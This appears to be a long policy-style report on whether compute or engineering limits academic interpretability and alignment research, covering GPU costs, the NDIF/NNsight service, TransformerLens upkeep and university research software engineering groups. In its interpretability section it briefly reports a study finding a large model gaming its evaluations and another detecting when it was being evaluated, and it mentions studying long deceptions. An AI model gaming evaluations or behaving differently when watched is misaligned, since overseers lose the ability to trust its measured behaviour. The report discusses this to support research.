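Influential language research doesn't always need a lot of hardware, since most highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth. But these correlations are much less useful for finding a binding constraint. Groups with many GPUs also tend to have famous members, company partners and perhaps engineers, which could make GPUs look more valuable than they are. When the researchers adjusted for the authors' and institutions' past record, the association in a slightly smaller sample fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentiles.

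Other problems make GPUs look less valuable. The data record the largest setup in each paper but not how long the researchers used it, so four GPUs count the same whether they ran for a day or a year. The data also include only papers that a conference accepted. A paper that used little compute may have needed a better idea to get in, and projects that failed for lack of GPUs are missing.

Even a perfect correlation would only describe differences between groups, but a funder needs to know what one more GPU-hour would do for a particular group. Of the two invented groups introduced at the start, the one with more GPU-hours completed more experiments. But it left half of those hours unused, so extra hours would not have helped it.

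### Questions that need very large models

People who see compute as the real limit reply that such studies leave out the research nobody could attempt without more of it. According to Gil and Jha, AI academics have resigned themselves to doing what their existing machines allow. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which none came from universities.

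This argument is serious for alignment research because some behaviours may appear only in very capable models. A model that cannot plan several steps ahead cannot carry out a long deception, so researchers cannot use it to study how to detect one. A group that wants to know how training produces such behaviour may have to train a large model more than once.

That costs far more than any university group can afford. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice CSET's estimate of the Pilot's whole allocation. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take 14 million A100-hours and cost $28 million. It would occupy the Center's entire cluster for more than six years. Even if an engineer could get the GPUs to run at full speed, it would take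 two and a half years, so better software cannot make up for the lack of compute.

An ordinary grant could not pay for that run either. The $156,000 that would pay for an engineer for a year buys 78,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.6% of the run. Compute determines which questions the group can study, but a little more of it would not make this one feasible. By the definition used here, engineering could still be the binding constraint for a funder with $156,000, while compute is the constraint for a government with $28 million.

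Academics cannot buy full access to some models, because companies offer them only through a text interface. Gil and Jha note that this limits the research academics can do. Some professors and students get more access by working inside a company, though they cannot always publish the results.

Running an open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model needs 500 gigabytes, while the typical academic's four GPUs hold at most 320. No engineer could fit it on those GPUs alone, and moving parts of it to main memory would make it very slow. Four rented machines with eight A100s each would hold the uncompressed model for $64 an hour, so 100 hours of experiments would cost $6,400, about as much as two weeks of an engineer's time. A group with a modest grant could afford that, but it would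 need somebody who can get the model running across four machines.

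## A shared service for interpretability: NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models running on GPUs so that researchers elsewhere can study the models' internals. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. Unlike most of the evidence so far, this case comes from interpretability research, and it shows what a few engineers can do when they work for a whole field instead of one group.

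### Why so many papers use weak models

*NNsight and NDIF* examines how far interpretability research lagged behind the best available models. NDIF's developers took 184 papers from a 2024 review of the field and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each, or estimated it from similar models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% relied on models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models existed. The developers write that the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers".

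The "may" is appropriate because 40% is a low bar. The engineering becomes very hard when a model no longer fits on one machine. But Mistral 7B, which anyone could download from September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU and takes up 15 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one research GPU. Researchers who chose a weaker model after that date were probably not avoiding multi-GPU software, though some had presumably started their projects earlier.

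Computing requirements explain some of the choices. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model needs over 500 times as much computation as the same experiment on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. That difference matters a great deal for the 800,000 patching runs in the earlier example.

Small models are also convenient. GPT-2 runs on a laptop, and researchers can compare their results with years of published work on it. Until recently, the best-known interpretability library was slow to support new models, so a student who wanted to use one might have had to add support for it first. This is an engineering barrier, but one person can remove it for everyone by adding the model to the library.

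Many questions don't need a large model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looks for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers chose Pythia because its training text is public, which let them count how often the models had seen each token. All but the smallest were nearly perfect at the task. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with a compressed copy of it. Having engineers on staff would not have changed the choice of models in either paper, though two papers are too few to show how common such cases are.

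Another possible reason is that the mechanisms of large models are harder to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested this on three kinds of circuit in six models and found that attention-layer design mattered more than model size. In models with the newer, more efficient design, circuits were concentrated in one or two components and were easier to locate. With only six models, the evidence is suggestive at best. The project used a free library and computing time from RunPod, a GPU rental company, so it had help with both engineering and compute.

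For alignment research, the case for large models is stronger. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents an interpretability tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a 2026 study that found a model with about 750 billion parameters gaming its evaluations and a trillion-parameter model able to tell when it was being evaluated. The study did not find these behaviours in smaller models. The 60.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that engineering holds back interpretability in general, but engineering may be a serious barrier for the questions that alignment groups most want to answer.

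### How an experiment reaches the model

Normally, a researcher who wants to change a model's internals has to run the model. NNsight separates the two jobs. *NNsight and NDIF* illustrates this with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in which setting three neurons to a high value makes the model reverse its meaning and answer "lie" instead of "truth". It works as follows:

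1. The researcher writes the change in ordinary PyTorch notation. One line sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". Another line marks the model's output for saving.
2. NNsight records these operations without running them and turns them into a graph. It can check at this stage whether the shapes of the data match, which catches some mistakes before the experiment uses any GPU time.
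3. If the researcher has added the setting `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model, without its parameters.
4. NDIF's server already has the model in memory. It inserts the researcher's operations at the right points and runs the prompt. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
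5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph has two kinds of node, values and operations. Let V be the values in the model and A its operations, and let V′ and A′ be the values and operations that the researcher adds. The experiment connects to the model through two sets of links:

getters ⊆ V × A′  and  setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, such as the output the researcher wants to save. A setter carries a value from the experiment into the model, such as the 10 for the three neurons. The links must not form a loop. For example, layer 20 depends on layer 10, so a researcher cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.

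This restricted format makes sharing practical. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code on a model, so each of them needs a separate copy. On NDIF, an experiment's changes apply only to its own run, so many groups can share one copy. The table shows how this divides the work for a group studying a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Task | On the group's own GPUs | Through NDIF |
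|---|---|---|
| Provide at least 140 gigabytes of GPU memory | Group or university | NDIF |
| Load the model and split it across GPUs | Student or engineer | NDIF's engineers |
| Keep the server and its software running | Student or engineer | NDIF's engineers |
| Write the intervention | Student | Student |
| Move and store the activations | Student | Student, over the internet |
| Check the result | Student | Student |

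Sharing saves more on hardware as models get larger. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter and fits on eight H200s, newer GPUs with 141 gigabytes each. Even at the H100 price of $3 an hour, renting eight for a year would cost about $210,000. A single group would pay mostly for idle time, but if the model were shared, other people could run experiments during that time.

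Moving data becomes harder, however. At 60 megabytes per second, the 13 terabytes of activations in the earlier example would take two and a half days to download, while the 13 gigabytes for the last token of each text would take under four minutes. The student can often avoid downloading the activations by doing the calculation on the server. For example, in activation patching, the student may need only the change in the relative probability of two answers.

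### How fast the service is

The developers first compared NNsight with three other libraries on the same machine. Patching a batch of 32 examples on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with each of the four. They concluded that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library for its features, not its speed.

They then compared running NNsight on a cluster node with sending the same experiment to NDIF, using models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so users skipped this step, but communication added a roughly constant delay to each experiment. NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. These tests used single batches, whereas users of a busy service may also have to wait for one another.

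The most similar public system is Petals, in which volunteers each host some layers of a model on their own GPUs. NDIF's developers ran both systems on one GPU and found them about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer and back. The patching test favors NDIF, since Petals was designed for ordinary use, but patching is what interpretability researchers need.

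NNsight can be much slower than newer tools when a model generates text. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) built one such tool, *OrigaMI*, on vLLM, a program that companies and universities use to run language models for many users at once. They changed one layer's activations in Llama 3.1 8B while the model was generating text. Compared with plain vLLM, each token took 2.5 times as long with NNsight, 5.4 times as long with the library TransformerLens, and 1% longer with OrigaMI. The older tools are slower because the CPU has to start every GPU operation separately.

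*vLLM-Lens* reports similar differences. The new tool recorded one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model 10.6 times as fast as the current version of NNsight for vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. A forthcoming version of NNsight matched it on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. In both cases, developers were testing their own product, but biased testing alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Patching experiments that process each prompt only once probably gain less.

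Better software can therefore help interpretability more than we would expect from the training techniques discussed earlier. Engineers can also reduce the conflict between speed and access. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention, which normally keeps no table of attention between tokens, to export the entries above a chosen threshold. This slowed text generation by about 5%, compared with 23% for recalculating the table.

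As with faster training, the saving for one group is small, so a tool like this is worth building only if many groups use it or if it makes new experiments possible. *vLLM-Lens* can do the latter. It reports running three lie-detection tests on a trillion-parameter model in under five minutes, using 16 H100s on four machines. It also reports that other tools did not support such models or were far too slow. Few academic groups have 16 H100s, so most would need access to hardware as well as the software.

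### Money, staff and users

The $9 million NSF grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of it. Open Philanthropy and other private funders have supported some of the researchers.

NDIF's team page lists a principal software engineer, two research software engineers, a technical outreach manager and the five professors who lead the project. At $156,000 each, the three engineers would cost $468,000 a year, about a fifth of the grant's annual average. The grant also pays for a national training programme, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

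The GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed eight H200s and 24 A40s, an older card with 48 gigabytes of memory. If an A40 rents for $1 an hour and an H200 for $3, renting all of them would cost about $420,000 a year. On these rough assumptions, the engineering NDIF uses is worth about as much as the hardware, while the typical academic group has some GPUs but no engineer.

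NDIF keeps the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", which presumably means ready for immediate use. It lists two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, as "warm". The H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for either of the larger models but not both, so even a well-staffed service can run short of GPUs.

Access is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of the NSF-funded computers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, while anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who do not write code can use a browser version. In late 2024, NDIF offered researchers early access to the 405-billion-parameter model in return for testing the system, so its first users did some of the engineering work.

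By mid-2026, more than 110 published papers had used NDIF or NNsight, and over 1,200 people had joined the project's Discord chat group. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also mentions more than 100 universities and labs. None of these figures measures active use. Like the paper count for the Center for AI Safety's cluster, this one includes some research that would have happened anyway. It also appears to include papers that used only the NNsight library, on the researchers' own GPUs. Those papers would be particularly useful evidence, because the project supplied them with software but no compute.

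### A copy of the service in Europe

A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested whether another university could run the same service (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). Working within a master's programme, they installed NDIF's software on a server with eight 48-gigabyte A6000 GPUs, following NDIF's public guide and getting advice from Northeastern. Students could set up a working copy once professional engineers had built and documented the system.

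The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The team chose 16 researchers from seven European countries out of 29 applicants. The participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. Use grew until the server received more than 700 requests on one day in late June. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%.

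These savings would be large if they were typical. A doctoral student who saves 20% of a 46-week working year gains about nine weeks. But few participants gave feedback, and the reported shares could come from as few as six people. Researchers who volunteered to try a new service were probably also more enthusiastic than most.

Most of the faults were engineering problems. Downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes, the server sometimes froze, and models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. Users asked for automatic retries and better handling of lost connections. The software could not put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2, which needs about half a gigabyte, took up a 48-gigabyte card by itself. The team had to work out how many GPUs each model needed by trial and error.

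Moving the system to a conventional university cluster was harder. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg lent the team eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Adapting the code from NVIDIA to AMD hardware took only modest changes, but NDIF's software relies on Docker, a packaging system the cluster did not allow for security reasons, so the team had to rewrite much of the set-up for a different packaging system. The cluster also ended every job after a fixed time, while a shared service has to run continuously. A skilled engineer could have done the rewriting faster but would still have needed the cluster's operators to change their rules.

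The most telling result is that users mostly chose GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, even though they could study a 70-billion-parameter model without paying for GPUs or having to split the model across them. Some may have been learning the system on a small model first, and the crashes must have discouraged others. The pilot had 16 users and lasted six weeks, so it cannot settle why they chose small models. But the result fits the view that many interpretability researchers use small models because these suit their questions, and not only because large ones are hard to run.

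### Who looks after the libraries

Most interpretability research depends on free libraries rather than a hosted service. These libraries need a lot of engineering but hardly any compute, so their upkeep is a good test of whether engineering is scarce.

TransformerLens is one of the most widely used interpretability tools. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created it but stopped working on it some time ago, and Bryce Meyer took over as main maintainer. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* records a $90,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2024. When that money ran out, Meyer looked for more on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. The proposal, *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, asked for $10,000 to pay him for two months, with a goal of $30,000 to cover the rest of 2025. Nanda paid for the first two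 months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

At the time, more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from well-known AI safety organisations. Spread over 500 repositories, the $90,000 stipend comes to $180 each, or the price of 90 GPU-hours. A working library probably helps a typical project more than $180 of GPU time would, but the maintainer had to raise his salary a few months at a time.

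Meyer has since stepped back. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says he became the primary maintainer in February 2026. He is a software engineer with ten years' experience who had worked with Meyer and first heard about the library from him. The handover went well. Larson released a major new version that April, and by June the project listed both men as maintainers. But the handover depended on a personal contact, which the field might not have next time.

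The library's history also shows the effects of too little engineering time. Earlier versions contained a rewritten copy of every type of model they supported. Larson says that adding models was the biggest difficulty, that support "lagged behind the field", and that differences from the original models caused bugs. The new version wraps the original models instead and supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families at the previous major release. That change took more than a year. At its release, the new version still lacked the old option for spreading a model over several GPUs, so groups with large models would have had to wait or keep using the older code.

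Wrapping the original model avoids the copying but creates a new dependence on Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of the library changed the format in which two popular model families return a layer's output, causing "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". For example, code that took the first item of the output used to get the activations for every text in a batch. After the change, it got only the first text's activations, without any error message.

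Dumas had written *nnterp*, an extension of NNsight that gives the parts of different models the same names. It checks each model when it loads, and these checks caught the problem on the first day. More GPU-hours would have let researchers get results faster, but the results would still have been wrong. The checks were available because one researcher had written them beforehand.

Other tools rely on NNsight too. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining the decisions of language models, requires it. If Northeastern's three engineers stopped maintaining NNsight, users of these tools might not notice until a new model failed to load, and the tools' developers would have to maintain NNsight themselves or rebuild on something else.

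This evidence supports having a few engineers maintain software for the whole field much more than it supports having every group hire its own.

### What the service cannot show

Users of NDIF depend on its choice of models. The featured ones date from 2024 and early 2025, although the service can load others on request. Jetstream2's *Inference Service Overview* shows that this US academic cloud was running newer models, such as Gemma 4 31B, in July 2026, but as an ordinary service that returns text. A university can evidently host a new model, but giving outsiders safe access to its internals takes additional work for each new design.

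Services of this kind don't give researchers access to closed models such as Claude. NDIF's developers think companies could offer similar access without revealing a model's parameters, but the companies would have to choose to do so. Researchers who are used to other tools may also find NNsight awkward. *vLLM-Lens* describes NNsight's graphs as hard to debug, and debugging them takes up time the service is meant to save.

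Relying on one service is risky as well. NSF's grant ends in April 2028, and a doctoral student who starts in 2026 may still be writing a thesis then. The code is public, so others could run it, as the Ansbach team did, but a small university without suitable GPUs could not run the 405-billion-parameter model itself.

The biggest problem with the claim is that NDIF provides both engineering and compute. How much of each a group gains depends on what it already has and which model it wants to study. The table uses the example of a group with four A100s, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total.

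| Model | Memory needed | What the group mainly gains from NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.5 gigabytes | Very little, since a laptop is enough |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 gigabytes | Engineering, since its own GPUs could hold the model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 gigabytes | Compute first, and engineering as well |

Only the middle row is a clear case of missing engineering. The claim would be strongly supported if most of NDIF's requests came from groups with enough GPU memory of their own. NDIF could check this by comparing its logs, which show the models people use, with answers to a short question at registration about their own GPUs.

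## University research software engineering groups

NDIF's engineers support researchers at many institutions, but most research software engineers work for a single university, either in a central group that serves many departments or inside one laboratory. A central group could give an alignment lab engineering help without the lab hiring anyone, if the university can recruit and keep good engineers.

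### From a workshop to a profession

Universities employed people to write research software long before 2012, but the job had no agreed name. In March of that year, the Software Sustainability Institute, a publicly funded British non-profit, held a workshop in Oxford. According to IRIS-HEP, a US institute for physics software, one discussion there turned to academic programmers' lack of institutional support and a career path. Five of the participants later wrote a conference paper, "The Research Software Engineer", and its title became the usual name for the job.

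According to *Our impact*, by the Institute for Research Software (formerly the Software Sustainability Institute), 56 people attended the first workshop for research software engineers (RSEs) in 2013 and voted unanimously to found a UK association. The number of university groups in the UK has grown from one, at University College London, to about 40, and there may now be 10,000 RSEs worldwide. The American association, US-RSE, passed 4,000 members in April 2026, though it defines RSEs broadly (Tapera, 2026, *US-RSE May 2026 Newsletter*). In 2025 it was still trying to get the job title into official labour statistics (US-RSE, 2025), so government figures on pay and vacancies are unlikely to help much.

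### How a central group works

Princeton started its group in late 2016 with one manager and one engineer. The group's director describes how it works in *An RSE Group Model* (Cosden, 2022). The university's computing department employs most of the engineers and assigns each of them to a "partner", such as a department, an institute or a single professor. A faculty committee chooses the partners from competing proposals. The partner typically pays up to half of the engineer's cost for one to three years, and the university pays the rest.

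When the partner is a department, its professors suggest projects. The engineer and the group's managers talk with each professor about the goals and the time needed, then choose projects with the head of the department. A project usually gets part of the engineer's time for six to nine months. Engineers spend about 85% of their time on the partner's projects and 15% on training, reviewing each other's code and other group activities. If a partnership ends, the engineer keeps a permanent job at the university while the group looks for a new partner.

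A partner can also pay the whole cost, in which case it employs the engineer and the central group helps with supervision. The job may end when the funding runs out.

Newcastle University in England charges by the day instead. *Software Engineers as Research Infrastructure* (Fitzgerald and Turner, 2024), written by two of its staff, describes a team of about 25 that works for the whole university. Professors budget for the engineers' time in their grant applications, much as they would for time on a microscope. About 80% of the team's work is software engineering for projects, 15% is project planning and help with grant proposals, and 5% is training. The training and proposal help are free for researchers.

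The daily rate has to cover the days that nobody pays for:

daily rate = annual cost / (working days × share of days charged)

Suppose an engineer costs $156,000 a year and works 220 days. If the team can charge for only 80% of those days, it must charge $886 a day to cover the cost, compared with $709 if it could charge for all of them. The extra $177 pays for training, proposals and keeping the engineer employed between projects. Newcastle recovers about 90% of its team's cost from charges. Fitzgerald and Turner think this is arguably too high, because it leaves engineers too little time for training and their own development.

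A team of 25 is large enough to keep employing an engineer who is between projects, which a lab with one engineer and one grant cannot do. *Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (Katz, McHenry et al., 2019) describes two other groups that spread the risk of such gaps. Manchester's group averages its staff costs over all projects, so engineers can switch projects without applying for a new job. When one project changed direction, the group replaced a mobile developer with a web developer at short notice. The other group, about 25 people at the Illinois supercomputing centre that houses NDIF's GPUs, builds general-purpose software and reuses it across grants. Its large projects pay for most of an engineer's time, so it can also take on small projects that fund only a quarter of a post.

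Paying for engineers out of grants is better evidence of demand than applying for free GPUs. But a professor who adds an engineer to a grant application may be asking the funder for more money rather than giving up GPUs of the same value.

### Engineers inside one laboratory

The alternative is for a professor to hire an engineer directly. The table compares the two arrangements in their simplest forms.

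| | Central group | Single laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The university's computing or research office | The professor or department |
| Choice of work | Agreed between the group and the researchers | The professor decides |
| When a grant ends | The engineer moves to another project | The job often ends too |
| Knowledge of the field | Depends on how long the engineer stays with one lab | Grows over the years |
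| When the engineer leaves | Colleagues may be able to take over | Work may stop |

The Society of Research Software Engineering's *RSE Landscape Review* (2022) found more engineers embedded in research groups than in central engineering groups, but its sample was small and unrepresentative. Many universities now mix the two models. The University of Bristol's *How to fund research software or cost it into grants* describes a pool of research software engineers who cost the same as postdocs. Each joins a research group for the length of a project, then moves to another.

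Princeton's engineers also stay with one partner for a long time. Cosden has observed that they can contribute much more after one or two years on the same project. But the project comes to depend on one person, and work can stall completely after that person leaves and before a replacement arrives.

Some labs manage without an engineer. *Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group* (Sutherland, Neang and Lee) compares two labs observed for five and nine years. An oceanography lab of about 18 people brought in software specialists, while a radio astronomy lab of about six had its researchers do the testing and code review themselves. People in both labs said better practices had made the work more manageable, and several of their software projects had been in active development for eight to ten years.

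The astronomy lab is about as big as a typical alignment group, and its researchers maintained programs of up to 120,000 lines themselves. The study did not measure how much science they gave up to make time for this, but it does show that a small group can maintain serious software without an engineer.

### A group that serves AI research

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has the kind of engineering team an alignment group might want. John (2025), in *Introducing the Kempner's Research & Engineering Team*, describes "industry-grade technical experts" who help researchers develop and run large computational projects. The institute's *Research Community* page adds that the team builds tools, trains researchers and helps them use its cluster well.

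The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* page lists 1,144 GPUs in that cluster. At the rental price assumed earlier, an engineer who recovered 0.8% of its annual capacity would cover their own cost, so hiring engineers is an easy decision there. But these pages only describe the team's duties, so they can't show how much research the engineers add. A university with a few dozen GPUs couldn't expect the same return.

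### Pay, contracts and retention

A university that creates an engineering post may still struggle to find someone suitable to fill it. *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025), a report on a meeting of NSF-funded software projects, describes software engineering teams as valuable to research but "the hardest to retain". The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025), on computing in physics, says the field competes directly with a wealthy industry that offers high salaries.

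The best data on RSEs' working conditions come from an international survey. Donnay (2026), in *RSE Survey Data Release*, reports that the 2026 round received over 950 responses from 55 countries. The organisers have released the data and plan to publish detailed analyses over the following year. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Current employment* page gives results from the 2022 round by country.

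| Country | Permanent contract, 2018 | Permanent contract, 2022 | Salary band containing the median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 78% | $90,000 to $109,999 |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 67% | £32,277 to £43,324 |
| Germany | 25% | 30% | €55,000 to €65,999 |

Contracts became more secure in all three countries, but a "permanent" job funded by project money may not outlast the project. In the US, 38% of respondents had jobs of this kind. The samples are also small and self-selected. Of the 99 American respondents who named their university, 15 worked at Princeton, which has an unusually large and well-funded group.

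The only recent figures for industry pay come from job sites. *Research Engineer Salary in United States during 2025*, from a site for AI jobs, reports a median of $200,000 from 445 salaries. Fast AI Jobs' *Research Engineer Salary at AI Startups (2026)* gives $300,000, but from only 76 postings. startup.jobs' *Startup Research Engineer Salary* gives a median of $224,504 for 816 postings and a figure of $445,948 for the United States, which shows how rough such numbers are. Employers that advertise salaries may also pay more than those that don't.

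The gap is still large. The midpoint of the salary range Princeton advertised for an engineer on its AI initiative is about a third below the $200,000 median. Payscale's *Average Research Software Engineer Salary* (2026) puts typical RSE pay lower still, at about $85,000. If a university had to pay $200,000, an engineer-week would cost about $3,850 before benefits, instead of the $3,000 assumed so far. A group that uses 200,000 GPU-hours a year would then need each week of engineering to save almost 1% of its compute bill, up from 0.75%.

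Engineers want more than money. The Software Sustainability Institute's *RSE Data Competition* page says that one in five RSEs previously worked in industry. Fitzgerald and Turner have hired people from industry who wanted more variety and a sense of purpose. An alignment group could presumably appeal to the same motives, but AI companies also hire engineers for safety research, and they pay far more.

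Princeton has published the most useful evidence on retention. In *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026), Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim describe how the university responded when engineers kept leaving for industry. Until late 2022 it had only two grades of research software engineer. It then created a full set of grades, let engineers advance without becoming managers, and set pay by comparison with the market. Approving a new post could take several months before the change and took weeks afterwards.

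Cosden and colleagues report that turnover to outside competitors fell from 70% over five years to about 7% over three. The unequal periods exaggerate the change. Six people left a group that averaged 8.7 members, and later two left a group that averaged 28.8, so yearly turnover fell from about 14% to 2%, about a sixfold drop. Eight departures are few, but if the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Other things changed too. Large technology companies cut many jobs in late 2022 and 2023, leaving fewer places to go, and many of the group's members had only recently joined.

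Turnover matters most to a lab that relies on one engineer. At 14% annual turnover, the lab has a 36% chance of losing that engineer to a competitor within three years, compared with 7% at 2.3% turnover.

After the reform, Princeton's group grew from 14 RSEs to 36 by 2026, working in 23 academic units. A university can evidently fill these posts if it offers permanent jobs at competitive pay, which suggests that the problem is more a lack of money for posts than a lack of engineers. However, few universities are as rich as Princeton, and most of these engineers don't need to know how language models work internally. Data on how long machine-learning posts take to fill would be better evidence, but a survey of people who already have RSE jobs cannot count vacancies.

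### What engineers add to research

In a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at 15 British universities, the Institute for Research Software found that 69% could not practically do their work without software. But like the Georgetown finding on talent, this doesn't measure what one more engineer would add.

Researchers who use RSE groups tend to be enthusiastic about them. The Society of Research Software Engineering's case study *Princeton University* reports that researchers who worked with Princeton's engineers said they could ask questions that had been impossible before. *For units such as departments, schools, or flagship projects*, by Aalto Scientific Computing at Aalto University in Finland, says the group's own surveys show that its service saves researchers significant time. Both reports come from organisations that promote RSEs, and neither compares the users with similar researchers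 who had no engineer.

Independent research on research software engineers (RSEs) has only recently begun. *I really don't like Gaussian processes. I wanna write Python libraries* (Lee, 2024), written for an Oxford doctoral thesis, reviewed the literature and found no systematic study of the role. The most ambitious attempt so far is *Understanding the Impact of Research Software Engineers on Scientific Software Development* (Bock, Sutherland and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington, which calls the effect of RSEs on software quality and productivity "understudied". The researchers plan about 80 interviews and are studying three privately funded teams at large US universities, whose engineers join labs for 3 to 15 months at a time.

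The original paper drew on 26 projects and five interviews. In a later presentation, Bock and colleagues report on 54 projects and 17 interviews, eight with RSEs and nine with their managers. They sorted the changes that 39 RSEs and 1,018 scientists had made to the projects' code by type. The RSEs did more of the work on automated testing and release, while the scientists wrote more of the documentation. (The interviewees also described how generative AI is changing their work.)

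This is a plausible division of labour. Automated tests help everyone who uses the code later, but they rarely help a student finish a paper, so students have good reason to neglect them. Scientists are better placed to explain what a program is for. But the result only describes who does what, and a project could have excellent automated tests without producing more research.

Projects also differed widely from the averages. The 1,018 scientists average about 19 per project, but the median project had four and one had 204. Bock and colleagues note that some of the people counted as scientists may be students or staff who act as engineers. In at least one project, RSEs were involved but none had changed the code. They may have given advice, which would not appear in the records of code changes.

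Researchers measuring the engineers' impact have to account for the fact that engineers don't join projects at random. Princeton's committee, for example, favours proposals with a clear opportunity for software to make a difference. If the labs it chooses would have published four papers a year anyway, and the others three, a simple comparison would suggest that the engineers added a paper a year even if they had contributed nothing. A comparison can also understate the engineers' impact if labs ask for an engineer because their software is in a bad state.

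Bock and colleagues plan to follow projects over time and compare them with similar projects that have no RSE. Suppose a project goes from two software releases a year to five after an engineer joins, while a matched project goes from two to three. The estimated effect is two releases a year, because one of the three extra releases would probably have happened anyway. This method is much better than a simple comparison, but a lab often gets an engineer because it has won a large grant, which may also pay for a postdoc and GPUs. The estimated effect of the engineer would then include the effects of the postdoc and GPUs.

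Research software engineers are also hard to find, since many have other job titles. *Finding RSEs* (2026) describes trouble recruiting them for a study, including spam responses and people who didn't turn up. Effects on publications also take time to appear, and the engineer may have moved to another lab by then. Even a study that finds a clear benefit from engineers will not show whether the labs would have gained more from GPUs of the same value.

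### Short-lived code and changing methods

RSE groups often aim to produce software that lasts, but much alignment code doesn't need to last. A student may write a script to test one idea about refusals, get an answer in a week and never run the script again. Careful design and thorough tests would be mostly wasted effort.

Whether a tool is worth an engineer's time depends on how often people use it before the method goes out of date. Let h be the engineer-weeks needed to build the tool, s the student-weeks it saves per experiment, and n the number of experiments that use it. If w_S is the cost of a student-week, the tool pays for itself when

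n × s × w_S > h × w_E

Suppose a tool takes six engineer-weeks at $3,000 each and saves half a student-week, worth $750, per experiment. It breaks even after 24 experiments, which would take a group that completes 20 a year over 14 months. If the group moves to a new method after six months, it recovers only $7,500 of the $18,000. Three such groups sharing the tool would run 30 experiments in those six months and save $22,500, more than the tool cost. The calculation leaves out experiments that would have been impossible without the tool, which could justify it much sooner.

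An alignment group could hold some of its code to stricter standards than the rest. The radio astronomers whom Sutherland and colleagues observed did this, with strict rules for shared analysis software and code on the "critical path to a paper", and looser ones for exploratory scripts. Code that loads models, records activations and restarts crashed jobs can stay useful through several changes of method, so an engineer's work on it is less likely to be wasted. But much of this code already exists in public libraries such as NNsight and TransformerLens, so a university engineer who writes another version for one lab may add little.

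Getting an engineer can also take months. At Newcastle, researchers usually have to request engineers' time in a grant application, and the funder may take months to decide. Princeton's 2024 call, *RSE24*, asked for letters of intent by the start of March and full proposals by the start of May, before any hiring could begin. By the time an engineer arrives, an alignment group may have dropped the method it wanted help with. Manchester swaps engineers when a project changes, which suits such a group better.

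Short consultations avoid most of the delay. The University of Birmingham offers free help alongside longer paid projects, according to its *Funded RSE Engagements* page, and Aalto's departments fund short-term help for their researchers. Such help would be enough to fix many of the faults that leave GPUs idle. For longer projects, Katz and colleagues report that Manchester found the minimum useful commitment to be about a fifth of an engineer's time. If a full-time engineer costs $156,000 a year, a fifth costs $31,200, three times the annual compute bill of the small group imagined earlier.

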